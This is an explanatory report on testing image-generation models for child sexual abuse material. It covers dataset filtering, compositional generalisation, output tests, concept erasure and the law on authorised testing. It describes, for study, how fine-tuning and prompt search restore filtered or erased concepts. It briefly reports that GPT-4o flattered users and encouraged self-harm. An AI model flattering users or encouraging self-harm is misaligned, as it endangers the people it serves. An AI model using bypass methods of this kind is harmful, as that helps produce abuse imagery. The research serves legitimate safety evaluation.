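A hash can't replace the image in this test. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, while its PDQ hash has only 256 bits, so a vast number of different pictures share each hash and it can't identify the original among them. PDQ also discards fine detail, which is largely what distinguishes one training image from others like it, so the loss on a blurry guess at the original would provide little information about the real image. A cryptographic hash doesn't work either, because it contains no usable information about what the picture looks like.

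A hotline that holds the images could run the test itself. If the model is open, hotline staff could download the weights and measure the loss on their own computers, without creating new abuse imagery or sending an image to anyone. If the model is closed, the company would have to give the hotline a copy of the weights, because otherwise the hotline would have to send the company noisy copies of the images, and the abuse would still be clearly visible at step 100.

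Hotlines also have enough images for a pooled test, which would be much stronger than testing images one at a time. For comparison, they would need similar abuse images that were definitely not in the training data. The date analysts first found an image can't establish that, because the image may have been online for years before anyone reported it.

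## How a model produces what its training data lacked

Even a perfect membership test would show only whether a particular image was in the training data. It wouldn't show what else the model can generate by combining concepts it learned from separate images, an ability researchers call composition.

### Small blue triangles

Users of early text-to-image models noticed that the models could draw things that probably weren't in the training data, such as a chair shaped like an avocado. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied this ability under controlled conditions, and later research on abuse imagery builds on their work. They trained diffusion models on pictures of single shapes. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which gives eight possible combinations. The training data included only four: large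 red circles and the three combinations that differ from them in one feature.

The models also learned to draw the other four combinations. Those that differ from a training picture in only one feature appeared after about 20 passes through the data. Small blue triangles, which differ from every training picture in at least two features, appeared quite suddenly after about 40 passes.

Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness with a simple calculation. Suppose that a picture requires $n$ separate abilities, and that in each period of training the model has a probability $p$ of acquiring any one of them. After $t$ periods, the probability that it has them all is

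$$P = \bigl(1-(1-p)^t\bigr)^n$$

With three abilities and $p = 0.1$, the model has a 52% chance of having any given ability after seven periods, but only a 14% chance of having all three. After 22 periods, those chances are 90% and 73%. The chance of having any given ability has less than doubled, while the chance of having all three is about five times as high. If large models behave similarly, one that fails to produce a combination may be only slightly weaker than one that succeeds.

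Composition also fails in ways that are hard to predict. Stable Diffusion 2.1 could change the colour of lizards and goldfish, but when prompted for a panda in an unusual colour, it tended to change the background or the lighting instead. Okawa and colleagues suspect that its training data contained only black-and-white pandas. They warn against applying results from their experiments on simple shapes directly to large commercial models.

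### Blond people in glasses

In their experiment on blond people in glasses, Kale and colleagues trained each model on 4,000 photographs of blond people without glasses and a varying number of photographs of people in glasses who weren't blond. When the number of photographs with glasses rose from 750 to 1,000, the share of generated images showing a blond person in glasses rose about fifteenfold, from about 0.1% to 1.5%.

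Okawa and colleagues had found similar thresholds. Their models learned to change a shape's colour from about ten examples, but needed considerably more to change the shape itself. They concluded that even if developers can't remove every harmful image from a dataset, the model may never learn to produce that kind of image if the number left is below the threshold.

A second test by Kale and colleagues makes this less reassuring. They used black hair instead of blond, and a sampling method designed to bring out the combination. With only 64 pictures of glasses, 9% of the generated images showed both features, and with 250, 27% did. The change of hair colour may account for some of the difference from the first test. But the first test also measures how often a model combines the concepts when nobody pushes it to, while the second measures how often it can when somebody tries. Because an offender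 will try, the second test is the better guide to capability, and it puts the safe number of leftover images much lower, if there is one at all.

### The same data can produce different abilities

What a model can compose depends on more than its training data. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, trained models on computer-drawn scenes with one to three objects, then asked them for scenes with more. The models had the same basic architecture and training pictures, and differed only in how they received the requested positions. One that received them as marks on a grid could place up to seven objects correctly, while another that received them as a list couldn't correctly place more than three.

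The difference fits the patch theory of Kamb and Ganguli, in which a network computes each part of a picture from its surroundings. In the successful model, each part of the picture depended mainly on the pixels and requested positions near it. When Bradley redesigned the list model to force this dependence, it produced pictures with nine objects after training on the same data.

The type of generator matters too. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, trained two types on the same four combinations of gender, hair colour and smile. The diffusion model could generate an unsmiling blond man, which was not among the four. The other model, which builds pictures from a fixed vocabulary of pieces, produced a badly distorted face. Diffusion models combined features less reliably when the training labels left some out, as ordinary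 web captions often do.

Diffusion models are much better at recombining familiar features than at going beyond the range they were trained on, though some recombinations also fail. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, found that models trained on three quarters of the possible pairings of colour and shape drew all the missing pairings correctly. When the pairings were of shape and number of objects, models trained on three quarters of them drew the right shape only 10% of the time. A model trained on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels failed at radii of 27 pixels or more.

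Sethi and colleagues also found that, for a fixed number of images, training on more distinct pairings helped more than repeating the same pairings more often. This is a problem for filtering because, if a filter misses a small, random share of a concept's images, the few that remain may still show the concept in many different settings.

Finding abuse images in a dataset doesn't prove that a model trained on it can generate such images. There may be too few for the model to learn from, or the model's design may prevent it from using them well. If models trained on LAION-5B can generate abuse imagery, that ability may come more from combining concepts learned separately than from the few thousand suspected images the audit found.

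### Removing children from the training data

Because a model might combine children with adult sexual content, the child-safety organisations Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend removing pictures of children from datasets that include such content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports the first thorough test of whether this works. The test used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, so the results may not hold for abuse material.

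They first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding pictures of children, meaning anyone under 18, in drawings as well as photographs and even if only part of the body is visible. The table shows the best method of each type on pictures of people from CC3M, a research collection of captioned web images:

| What the detector uses | Child images found | Other images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
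| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| Image only | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Image and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% |

The last detector combines a crude keyword search with an AI model that answers questions about images. The search also matches parts of words, so it flags any caption containing "celebration" because that word includes "brat".

Creţu and colleagues used this detector to filter CC3M and LAION-Face, a larger collection of web pictures with faces. The detector removed 27% of CC3M, and their estimates imply that about three quarters of the removed pictures showed no child. At least 9,800 pictures of children remained. On LAION-Face, the detector found only 87.3% of the pictures of children and left about 519,000. A better detector existed for that collection, but running it would have taken almost 33 years at the speed they measured.

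Commercial models are trained on far more images. If 7% of the images in a two-billion-image dataset showed children, the same share as in CC3M, a filter that found 93.9% of them would still miss about 8.5 million.

### How many tries it takes

Creţu and colleagues then trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered collections and asked more than 1,100 people to judge the pictures the models generated. A picture counted as a success if the person judging it was at least slightly confident that it showed a child wearing glasses.

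They measured difficulty by the number of queries, or generated pictures, that a user needs for a 95% chance of at least one success. Let $r$ be the probability that a single query succeeds. One query fails with probability $1-r$, and if the queries are independent, all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-r)^n$. The probability of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

The measure, $Q$, is the smallest $n$ for which this is at least 0.95. For the filtered CC3M model it was 12. Creţu and colleagues don't state $r$, but it follows from the formula. Since 12 queries were enough, $(1-r)^{12}$ is at most 0.05, so

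$$r \ge 1-0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.221$$

Eleven queries were too few, so $r$ must be below $1-0.05^{1/11} \approx 0.238$. Between 22% and 24% of single queries succeeded, even though the filter had removed almost 94% of the child images. The same calculation gives the success rates for the other tests of filtered models:

| Test | Training collection | Queries needed | Implied success rate per query |
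|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts written by the researchers | CC3M | 12 | 22–24% |
| Prompts written by the researchers | LAION-Face | 9 | 28–31% |
| Automated search for better prompts | CC3M | 9 | 28–31% |
| Automated search for better prompts | LAION-Face | 7 | 35–39% |

Koltermann (2026) reports in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* that filtering added up to about ten queries. The unfiltered CC3M model must therefore have needed only about two, which implies a success rate of roughly 80%. Filtering cut the success rate to less than a third of that, but ten more attempts were enough to make up for the loss.

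For small values of $r$, $Q$ is about $3/r$. The two rates on either side of the threshold for blond people in glasses, 0.1% and 1.5%, correspond to about 3,000 and 200 queries. At five seconds a picture, 3,000 queries take just over four hours, so even a 0.1% success rate may not stop someone who has a model on their own computer.

Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work even less well on commercial models, because more pictures of children remain after filtering a larger dataset. The lower numbers for LAION-Face are consistent with this, but they don't isolate the effect of size, because LAION-Face also contains only faces and the filter missed twice as large a share of its child images.

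Filtering also changed the apparent age of the children in the generated pictures, which the query count doesn't show. People judged the children in successful pictures to be about seven and a half years old on average when the model was unfiltered, and about 15 when it was filtered. Some of the filtered model's "successes" may have looked like young adults to other viewers. Filtering therefore had more effect than the number 12 suggests, though a 15-year-old is still a child.

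### Putting a missing concept back

Anyone with a model's weights can also train it further. Creţu and colleagues lightly fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary pictures of children, without selecting for glasses. The CC3M model then needed one more query than its unfiltered counterpart, and the LAION-Face model needed no more. The children in the generated pictures still looked older than those from the unfiltered models, but fine-tuning reversed at least half of the age shift.

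Filtering also made no significant difference when models were fine-tuned to depict a particular child. The test was small, with three children and five people judging the pictures, so it could have missed a modest effect.

A better filter wouldn't solve this problem. To simulate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character that could not have been in the training data because it first appeared after the model was trained. Neither its name nor 20 descriptions produced a picture of it. After fine-tuning on pictures of the character, the model produced Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 images.

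The name "Sprigatito" contains "gatito", Spanish for "little cat", which might have helped the model. The test was therefore repeated with the letters scrambled, and 85 of 100 images succeeded. The model's training data certainly included many cats and cartoons, so Sprigatito was easier to learn than something wholly unfamiliar. But a model trained without images of children would have a similar advantage, because its training data would include adults.

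Clean training data therefore doesn't prove that a model can't produce a kind of image. The model may compose it from other concepts, and if the weights are open, someone can add whatever is missing. Even if a developer truthfully states that a dataset contained no abuse images, or no children at all, a hosting platform still doesn't know what later users did to the model.

### Missing playgrounds and older mothers

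Removing pictures of children also removes whatever else is in them. The filtered LAION-Face model was much worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures with a face in them show a child. The filtered CC3M model had no significant trouble. More than half of the pictures in CC3M show no people, so filtering probably left enough pictures of empty playgrounds for the model to learn from.

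When asked for a mother, the filtered models produced women who looked about 9 to 12 years older than those from the unfiltered models. The filtered LAION-Face model also produced more paintings and other stylised pictures of women instead of photographs. A standard measure of image quality showed no significant change in six of eight comparisons, so it would not have revealed most of these differences.

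Creţu and colleagues tried a filter with fewer false alarms to test whether wrongly removed images were the cause. It fixed two of the problems on LAION-Face but made the CC3M model worse at generating playgrounds. A developer who filters images of children out of training data should therefore test related concepts one by one. According to Koltermann, Creţu complained that many companies publicly support the child-safety recommendations without disclosing which measures they have adopted or how well those measures work.

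### The case for filtering

Filtering is still worth doing for some models. On a closed model, every extra query gives the company another chance to notice. Suppose that its monitoring catches one in five attempts and that it then closes the account. The chance that a user gets the picture before being caught is

$$\frac{0.8\,r}{0.2+0.8\,r}$$

This falls from 76% when $r$ is 80%, as for the unfiltered CC3M model, to 48% when $r$ is 23%. That is a real reduction, although a determined user can open several accounts. Creţu and colleagues tested filtering only on its own and say researchers still need to study it together with other safeguards.

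Broader filtering can achieve more. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier model, GLIDE, whose developers removed all pictures of people from its training data and then couldn't get it to draw any. But few customers would want an image generator that can't draw people. Removing only adult sexual content would leave the model more useful, but such content is hard to define and therefore hard to filter. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 excluded images that software had rated as very likely to be explicit, but other researchers still got sexually explicit pictures from the model.

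Removing known CSAM from training data by hash matching is worthwhile whatever it does to a model's general abilities. A model can't memorise a photograph of a victim if it was never trained on it, and no survivor should have to accept a company training a model on a record of their abuse.

Filtering has worked better on some kinds of knowledge in language models. Kale and colleagues cite studies in which it reduced harmful capabilities, including *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which found that filtering the training text also made open models more resistant to tampering. One likely reason is that specialist knowledge is harder to compose. A language model that has never read the result of an obscure experiment usually can't work it out from two common facts, whereas an image model can put glasses on almost any face. Restoring specialist knowledge is also harder, because someone has to find the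 specialist texts. Creţu and colleagues needed only ordinary pictures of children to restore an image model's ability to draw them.

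## Testing capability by generating images and classifying them

The most direct way to find out what a model can generate is to run it. A tester gives the model a set of prompts, checks the pictures and reports what share of them is unsafe. The tester doesn't need the training data or even the weights, so the method also works on closed services.

### How a safety evaluation works

Most evaluations follow the same steps:

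1. The testers write or collect prompts for the kinds of harm they want to measure.
2. They run each prompt several times with different starting noise, because a single run may happen to give a harmless picture.
3. An image classifier or a group of human raters decides whether each picture is unsafe.
4. The testers divide the number of unsafe pictures by the total, often separately for each kind of harm.

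*When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) is a typical example. It covered ten Stable Diffusion models, with 20 runs per prompt and 24,000 images in all, and used commercial moderation classifiers from the company Hive. Human raters judge unclear cases better, but then someone has to look at every image.

The percentage of unsafe images depends heavily on the prompts. Suppose a model produces an unsafe image for 40% of provocative prompts and for none of the harmless ones. It scores 40% on a set of provocative prompts, but 10% on a set that is three quarters harmless.

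### Benchmarks and system cards

Schramowski and colleagues published I2P, one of the first standard sets of prompts, in 2023. Its 4,703 prompts cover hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. About 39% of the images that Stable Diffusion generated from them were inappropriate. In *Unsafe Diffusion*, from the same year, Qu and colleagues found that 14.56% of the images from four models were unsafe. One of their four sets of prompts consisted of ordinary photo captions, so the lower figure doesn't mean that their models were safer.

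Later benchmarks cover harms that early ones missed. For example, a classifier that judges the scene in a picture may miss an insult written on a shop sign. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) introduces ToxicBench, which tests whether models put offensive text into their pictures. It also measures picture quality, since a model that produced only blurred images could pass a safety test.

Developers publish some of their own test results in system cards or model cards, which describe a model and how the developer tested it. These cards vary a lot. For DALL-E 2, OpenAI reported internal testing and independent red teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful output. According to Kamachee and colleagues, Stability AI reported no red teaming for sexual content before it released Stable Diffusion, and developers of video generators still rarely reported on their safeguards in 2025.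 Casper and colleagues add that model cards often leave out basic facts, such as how much training data the developer filtered, which makes models hard to compare.

None of these benchmarks measures CSAM directly. Kale and colleagues note that prompting for it is illegal in the United States, so developers report either testing stand-in concepts or skipping this testing. A low rate for sexual content in a system card therefore doesn't measure how often the model produces CSAM.

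### Requests for adults that produced children

Most safety benchmarks use prompts likely to produce harmful content. In *Systematic Analysis of the Unintentional CSAM-Generation-Potential of Text-to-Image Models*, Göller and Steinebach (2026) instead tested how often models produce sexualised images of minors when the user asks for adults. They generated 400,000 erotic images with six widely used generators, explicitly specifying adults in every prompt, and checked the results with age-estimation models.

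All six generators produced images of people whom the age estimators classified as minors. The share was as high as 36%, according to ATHENE (2026), the German research centre behind the study. These were ordinary generators that anyone might use, so a user can get such an image without wanting it or fine-tuning a model.

Because the prompts specified adults, the researchers never requested an illegal image. But the models still generated images that may be illegal, and ATHENE describes no other precaution. It warns that possessing such images, even unintentionally, can be a criminal offence in Germany. Other testers therefore can't rely on adult-only prompts as a legal safeguard.

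The 36% also depends on the age estimators. Even the best ones are off by about four years on average on photographs of real people, so they will mistake some 19-year-olds for minors and some 16-year-olds for adults. A generated person has no real age to check against, so the best available standard is how old the person looks to human viewers.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

If testers know how often their classifier errs, they can correct for it. Let $p$ be the true share of unsafe images, $s$ the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags, and $f$ its false positive rate. The share of all images that it flags is then

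$$q = sp + f(1-p)$$

The first term counts the unsafe images it catches and the second counts the false alarms. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

A high rate stays fairly high after this correction. Suppose the age estimators recognise 90% of minors and wrongly flag 10% of adults. A flagged share of 36% then corresponds to a true share of 32.5%. If they instead wrongly flag 25% of adults, the true share is still about 17%.

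Low rates are much more fragile. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025) compares three ways of detecting children in pictures, of which the best found 75.3% of them. Suppose that a detector this sensitive flags 250 out of 10,000 generated images, or 2.5%. The true share depends on a false positive rate that the testers may know only roughly:

| False positive rate | Corrected share of images showing a child |
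|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.7% |
| 1% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 0.7% |
| 2.5% | 0% |

With a false positive rate of 2%, about 199 of the 250 flagged images would be false alarms. The detector would also miss about 17 of the 68 images that showed a child.

Testers can estimate both error rates by running the classifier on pictures that people have labelled. These pictures have to resemble the generated ones, because a classifier that works well on holiday photographs may do badly on drawings or slightly distorted faces. Testers can also have people review every flagged image. This removes most of the false alarms, but the testers still have to divide by $s$ to account for the images the classifier missed.

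### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose now that a test of 1,000 images finds nothing unsafe and that the classifier makes no mistakes. The true rate could still be above zero. By the formula that Creţu and colleagues used to count queries, a model that gives an unsafe image with probability $r$ has a $(1-r)^{1000}$ chance of passing the test, which is about 5% for $r = 0.3\%$. By the usual 95% standard, the test therefore rules out rates above about 0.3%, but not 0.3% itself. At that rate, another 1,000 images would include at least one unsafe image with about 95% probability. For a test of $n$ images, the highest rate that a clean result leaves open is

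$$1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test of 10,000 images finds no unsafe ones, the upper limit on the model's rate of unsafe images falls to 0.03%. At that rate, a service that generates 10 million images a day could still produce 3,000 unsafe ones daily. A model with a rate of 0.1% would pass a 1,000-image test more than a third of the time.

An imperfect classifier raises the upper limit that a test can place on the rate of unsafe images. If the classifier catches only 75.3% of unsafe images, a test that flags none of 1,000 images is still consistent with a rate of about 0.4%.

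The calculation also assumes that the images are independent, which they usually aren't. Suppose the testers ran 50 prompts 20 times each, and each prompt gave an unsafe image either every time or never. Repeating a prompt would then add no information, so the test would effectively have 50 samples instead of 1,000. If none of the images were unsafe, up to 5.8% of similar prompts could still produce unsafe ones. With real models, repeats add some information but usually less than new prompts do, so running 1,000 different prompts once each is usually better for finding rare failures than running 50 prompts 20 times.

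### Other prompts and altered weights

Even a very large test supports a limit only for prompts like those tested. An offender can try many wordings and keep whichever works, rather than picking prompts at random from a benchmark. Kale and colleagues say it isn't yet clear how anyone could test a model's capabilities exhaustively.

Adapters make this harder because many respond to a trigger word that their maker chose. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, examined 13,224 adapters with detailed training records and found that 12.4% used a rare trigger word. The word is usually just a convenient name for a new character or product, but a tester who doesn't know it may never see the adapter's subject. When the suspected subject is CSAM, Africa and colleagues rule out inspecting the outputs, since generating them may be illegal.

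The weights can change too. Casper and colleagues cite research in which even harmless fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that had seemed relatively safe. They want developers to test models after deliberately tampering with them, to get a more realistic picture of the risk from an open release. But such a test covers only the modifications the testers thought of. Casper and colleagues believe that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical goal is to make undoing them require a lot of effort.

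### Concepts that disappear only from ordinary outputs

A developer may also alter the weights to make a model safer. Concept erasure is meant to stop a model from generating one concept, such as churches or Van Gogh's style, while leaving its other abilities intact. If the concept no longer appears when a user asks for it, the erasure seems to have worked.

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested whether erasure methods really remove a concept from a model. They used seven methods to erase ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They first gave the altered models ordinary prompts naming the erased concept, then ran harder tests designed to bring out anything the models had retained. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, taking the higher result from two of the harder tests. The last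 column shows how often it recognised unrelated concepts that the models were supposed to keep.

| Erasure method | Erased concept, ordinary prompts | Erased concept, harder tests | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 52.2% |
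| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |

With ordinary prompts, all seven methods look successful. But the classifier recognised the concepts in only about 78% of the original model's pictures, so UCE's 71.2% means the altered model could still draw them almost as reliably as before. Ordinary prompts also give little idea of which methods work best, since ESD-u did better than Task Vector with them but much worse in the harder tests.

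Lu and colleagues explain these results with two kinds of erasure. In the first, avoidance, the model stops connecting the prompt with the concept but can still generate it. In the second, removal, the model becomes much less likely to generate images of the concept, whatever the input. UCE and the two ESD methods mostly behave like avoidance, gradient ascent behaves more like removal, and other methods show a mix of both.

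Removing a concept seems to damage unrelated ones. The three methods that did best in the harder tests also did the most damage of this kind. This makes their good results harder to interpret, because a model that draws everything worse will also draw the target concept worse, even if the method did not fully remove it.

A model can also pass one hard test and fail another. STEREO had the lowest rates in the table, but in a different test the erased concept reappeared in 21.2% of images. That test gives the model some visual information about the concept, so it probably overstates what the weights retained. Still, the result supports Lu and colleagues' recommendation to use several kinds of tests.

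The experiments used harmless concepts and a model from 2022. They didn't cover broader, more complicated concepts such as violence, which might be easier or harder to erase. But if a model doesn't produce a concept when given ordinary prompts, a hosting platform shouldn't accept that as proof that the developer has removed the capability.

### What output tests can establish

A confirmed unsafe image shows that the model that produced it can generate unsafe images. Testers don't need to know exactly how often it does so, or whether it learned from similar images or combined separate concepts.

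Output tests are also good for comparing two versions of a model. Suppose that a classifier flags a share $q_1$ of the old version's images and $q_2$ of the new version's, for the same prompts. The corrected difference is

$$p_1 - p_2 = \frac{q_1-q_2}{s-f}$$

The false positive rate is no longer in the numerator, so it matters much less. If the flagged share falls from 6% to 4% and $s$ is 75.3%, the true share has fallen by about 2.7 percentage points, whether the false positive rate is 0.5% or 2%. This assumes the classifier has the same error rates on both versions, which may not hold if the new version produces images in a different style.

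The results are most useful for closed services because the company can test the whole system, including its filters. Suppose a model produces an unsafe image for 2% of a certain kind of request, and a filter blocks 95% of these images. Users then receive an unsafe image for 0.1% of such requests. This figure stays relevant as long as the company keeps the same model and filter and people make similar requests. If the company released the weights, anyone running the model without the filter would get an unsafe image for 2% of these requests.

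A company can also act on a bad result. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. After an April 2025 update, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI can't do the same for its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

However, the safety of a closed service depends on the company that runs it. In January 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, sampled images that users had made with Grok, Elon Musk's AI tool, after it gained a one-click editing feature. CCDH's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates from this sample that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Not all sexualised images are illegal, so these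 figures don't measure the amount of CSAM.

CCDH's method avoids the problem of choosing realistic prompts, because it counts what a service produced for its users. The classification can still be wrong, and the count comes only after the harm has happened. Outsiders can't do the count when users' images are private, so the company would have to do it itself or give an auditor access.

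## What the law allows and what harmless stand-ins can show

When the suspected content is CSAM, running an output test would be a crime for almost everyone, even if done to make the model safer. Testers therefore rely on the few bodies that may lawfully run the test, or use a harmless stand-in concept.

### Who may do what

Kale and colleagues set out the position of four groups, mainly under American law:

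| | General public | AI developers and hosting companies | Reporting hotlines | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May access CSAM | No | Generally no | Yes | Yes |
| May access hashes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May train on CSAM | No | Generally no | Yes | Yes |
| May generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

Entries marked "Generally no" have narrow exceptions. For instance, a company that detects CSAM on its own platform may in certain cases compute embeddings from it to train a detector. Hotlines can also give other organisations limited, secure access for building detection tools. The last row has no such exceptions, even for hotlines.

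### The United States

Kale and colleagues trace the American ban on intentionally generating CSAM to a 2003 statute. Federal law gives a defence to someone who possesses fewer than three such images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. That might help a person who came across one by accident, but not a company that sets out to generate them. In 2026, Kale and colleagues were still asking policymakers for a legal way for vetted institutions to test models securely.

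A recent US court ruling doesn't protect companies that test models for child abuse imagery. Gullon-Scott (2026) reports in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain* that a federal appeals court decided *United States v. Anderegg* in October 2026. The court held that the First Amendment protects private possession of AI-generated abuse images at home if they depict no real person and never leave the house. Judge John Z. Lee invited the Supreme Court to revisit the precedents from 1969 and 2002 that led to this result. A company tests models in an office or a data centre, and it can't be sure beforehand that a model won't reproduce a real child's face. The ruling also binds federal courts in only three states.

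### Britain's new offence

In Britain it was already illegal to make, possess or distribute AI-generated CSAM, but not to possess a model built to produce it. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating such images, or to possess or supply one, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so an adapter file counts.

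Parliament has passed this offence, but the official text still marked it as prospective, meaning not yet in force, on 25 August 2026. The government has since brought other parts of the Act into force, so anyone who wants to rely on the offence should check whether it is now in force too.

According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, published in May, the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for CSAM and will not criminalise AI developers. A general base model that can produce CSAM by combining concepts was not obviously "made or adapted for use" in doing so. Showing through an output test that a model can produce CSAM would therefore not show that anyone had committed the offence. But an adapter trained on abuse images could fall under it even if the training went so badly that the pictures it produces are useless.

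A hosting company commits no offence by storing a user's model if it doesn't know what the model is and promptly removes it on finding out. The Act doesn't specify how strong the evidence has to be before a company "knows", so a platform that scans uploads will have to decide whether a high score counts as knowledge. The Act also provides defences for preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies, and for Ofcom and those who assist it. These defences apply only to the model, because generating an image with it is a separate offence with its own defences.

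### Britain's testing defence

The same Act lets a minister authorise people to test models. Lord Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, introduced the plan, which also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The Act allows testing for two purposes:

- investigating whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material
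- testing whether people could use it to create such material.

These are the questions of specialisation and capability, so an authorised tester could examine a suspicious adapter as well as a general model. The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees and withdraw the authorisation, and breaking a condition can be made a crime.

This part of the Act has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it only lets the minister make regulations that would create the defence. The government does not appear to have made any by early December. Unless regulations exist, a company that generates CSAM to test its model can't use the defence. When the plan was still an amendment, the technology news site DIGIT reported prematurely that the government had approved charities and technology firms to test AI systems.

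### The European Union

EU countries write their own criminal law, but a 2011 directive sets minimum rules. The directive covers realistic images of children who don't exist, including photorealistic AI images. Each country may exempt images that someone makes and keeps purely for private use, if they used no real abuse images to make them and there is no risk of the images spreading.

The offences in the directive apply to conduct "without right". According to its preamble, this wording allows countries to provide a defence for medical, scientific or similar purposes. A country could probably use this to authorise model testing, but the directive doesn't authorise anyone by itself. In February 2024 the European Commission proposed a replacement that explicitly deals with AI-generated material. Any replacement has to pass into national law before it helps a tester, so for now testers have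 to check the law of each country where they work.

### Should anyone be allowed to run the test?

The government argues in the *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2025) that testers who fear prosecution can't establish whether a model is safe. With a legal defence, a company could find a model's weaknesses and "design out harmful outputs" before release. This argument is strong because, without such a test, the first people to learn that a model can produce CSAM may be offenders.

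The most obvious objection is that the test creates the material it is meant to prevent. If the model has learned a real victim's face, the test may produce a new abuse image of that person, who never agreed to it. Kale and colleagues also warn that exposure to CSAM and having to think like an offender can cause trauma. Test records are dangerous too, because a list of prompts that worked is a guide for offenders. Parliament seems to have anticipated this. The Act extends the offence of possessing a guide to sexually abusing children to cover guides for making abuse images, and the minister may create a defence to that offence as well.

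How much illegal material a test creates depends on what the tester wants to know. If a test produces $k$ illegal images and they are rare among its outputs, chance typically shifts the estimated rate by about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of its value. A tester who wants the rate to within 10% therefore has to create about 100 illegal images, however rare they are. But a tester who only wants to know whether the model can produce one can stop at the first, so the test creates at most one if a classifier spots it immediately. If 3,000 independent pictures contain none, the rate for prompts of that kind is probably below 0.1%.

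The case for authorised testing is fairly convincing for unreleased models, because the developer can still retrain them or change their filters. It is weaker for open weights, because users keep their copies even if the model fails a test, and they can fine-tune a model that passes.

### Three premises behind a stand-in

Most testers will have to use a lawful concept as a stand-in and reason from the result. Creţu and colleagues split the American definition of CSAM into two concepts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. They kept the first and replaced the second with wearing glasses. Kale and colleagues replaced both with blond hair and glasses.

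To draw conclusions about CSAM from such a test, one has to assume that:

1. the model learns the stand-in about as easily as the real concept
2. the stand-in combines with other concepts in much the same way
3. testers can recognise it in the outputs about as reliably.

### Glasses for nudity

The first premise is doubtful for glasses. They are small and always sit in the same place on the face, whereas nudity changes the appearance of the whole body. Okawa and colleagues found that their models needed considerably more examples to learn some features than others, so a threshold measured for glasses may be wrong for nudity.

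The training data may also contain very different amounts of the harmful content and its harmless stand-in. Stable Diffusion 2's filter for explicit images presumably left most pictures of glasses in place, so a test with glasses would not measure the filter's effect.

The second premise also has a problem. Children wear glasses, so some of the child pictures that Creţu and colleagues' filter missed probably showed glasses too. Their filtered models may have learned the combination partly from these direct examples. If so, the results overstate how well the models combine concepts they have only seen separately. Kale and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because none of its training pictures showed both features. But success with one pair of concepts is weak evidence about another. In Sethi and colleagues' experiments, models that could combine any colour with any shape mostly failed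 to combine shapes with numbers of objects.

As for the third premise, glasses are much easier to recognise than sexually explicit content. Almost anyone can see whether a face has glasses, but people may disagree about what counts as sexually explicit. Kale and colleagues also note that no standard CSAM dataset exists for evaluation, because accessing one would be illegal. A developer therefore can't measure a classifier's error rates on real abuse images, which it would need to correct the share of images that the classifier flags.

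Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that success is hard to define. An offender may want a photorealistic picture, a certain age or the likeness of a particular child, and each requirement changes how many attempts are needed. As is standard practice, they also trained only the denoising network from scratch. They reused a text encoder and an image-compression network that had already been trained on data their filter did not cover.

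### Apparent age

Another option is to test how old the people in lawful pictures look, which researchers also do to study adapters. Apparent age satisfies the first premise better than glasses do, because age is part of the real concept.

The second premise is the weak point, because a test on ordinary portraits doesn't combine age with sexual content, and the combination may change the result. For example, the generators that Göller and Steinebach tested produced apparent minors in response to erotic prompts that specified adults. A model that draws adults at the right age in ordinary portraits could still fail in this way.

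Age is also harder to judge than whether someone is wearing glasses, especially near the legal threshold of 18, so the method is most useful for distinguishing young children from middle-aged adults.

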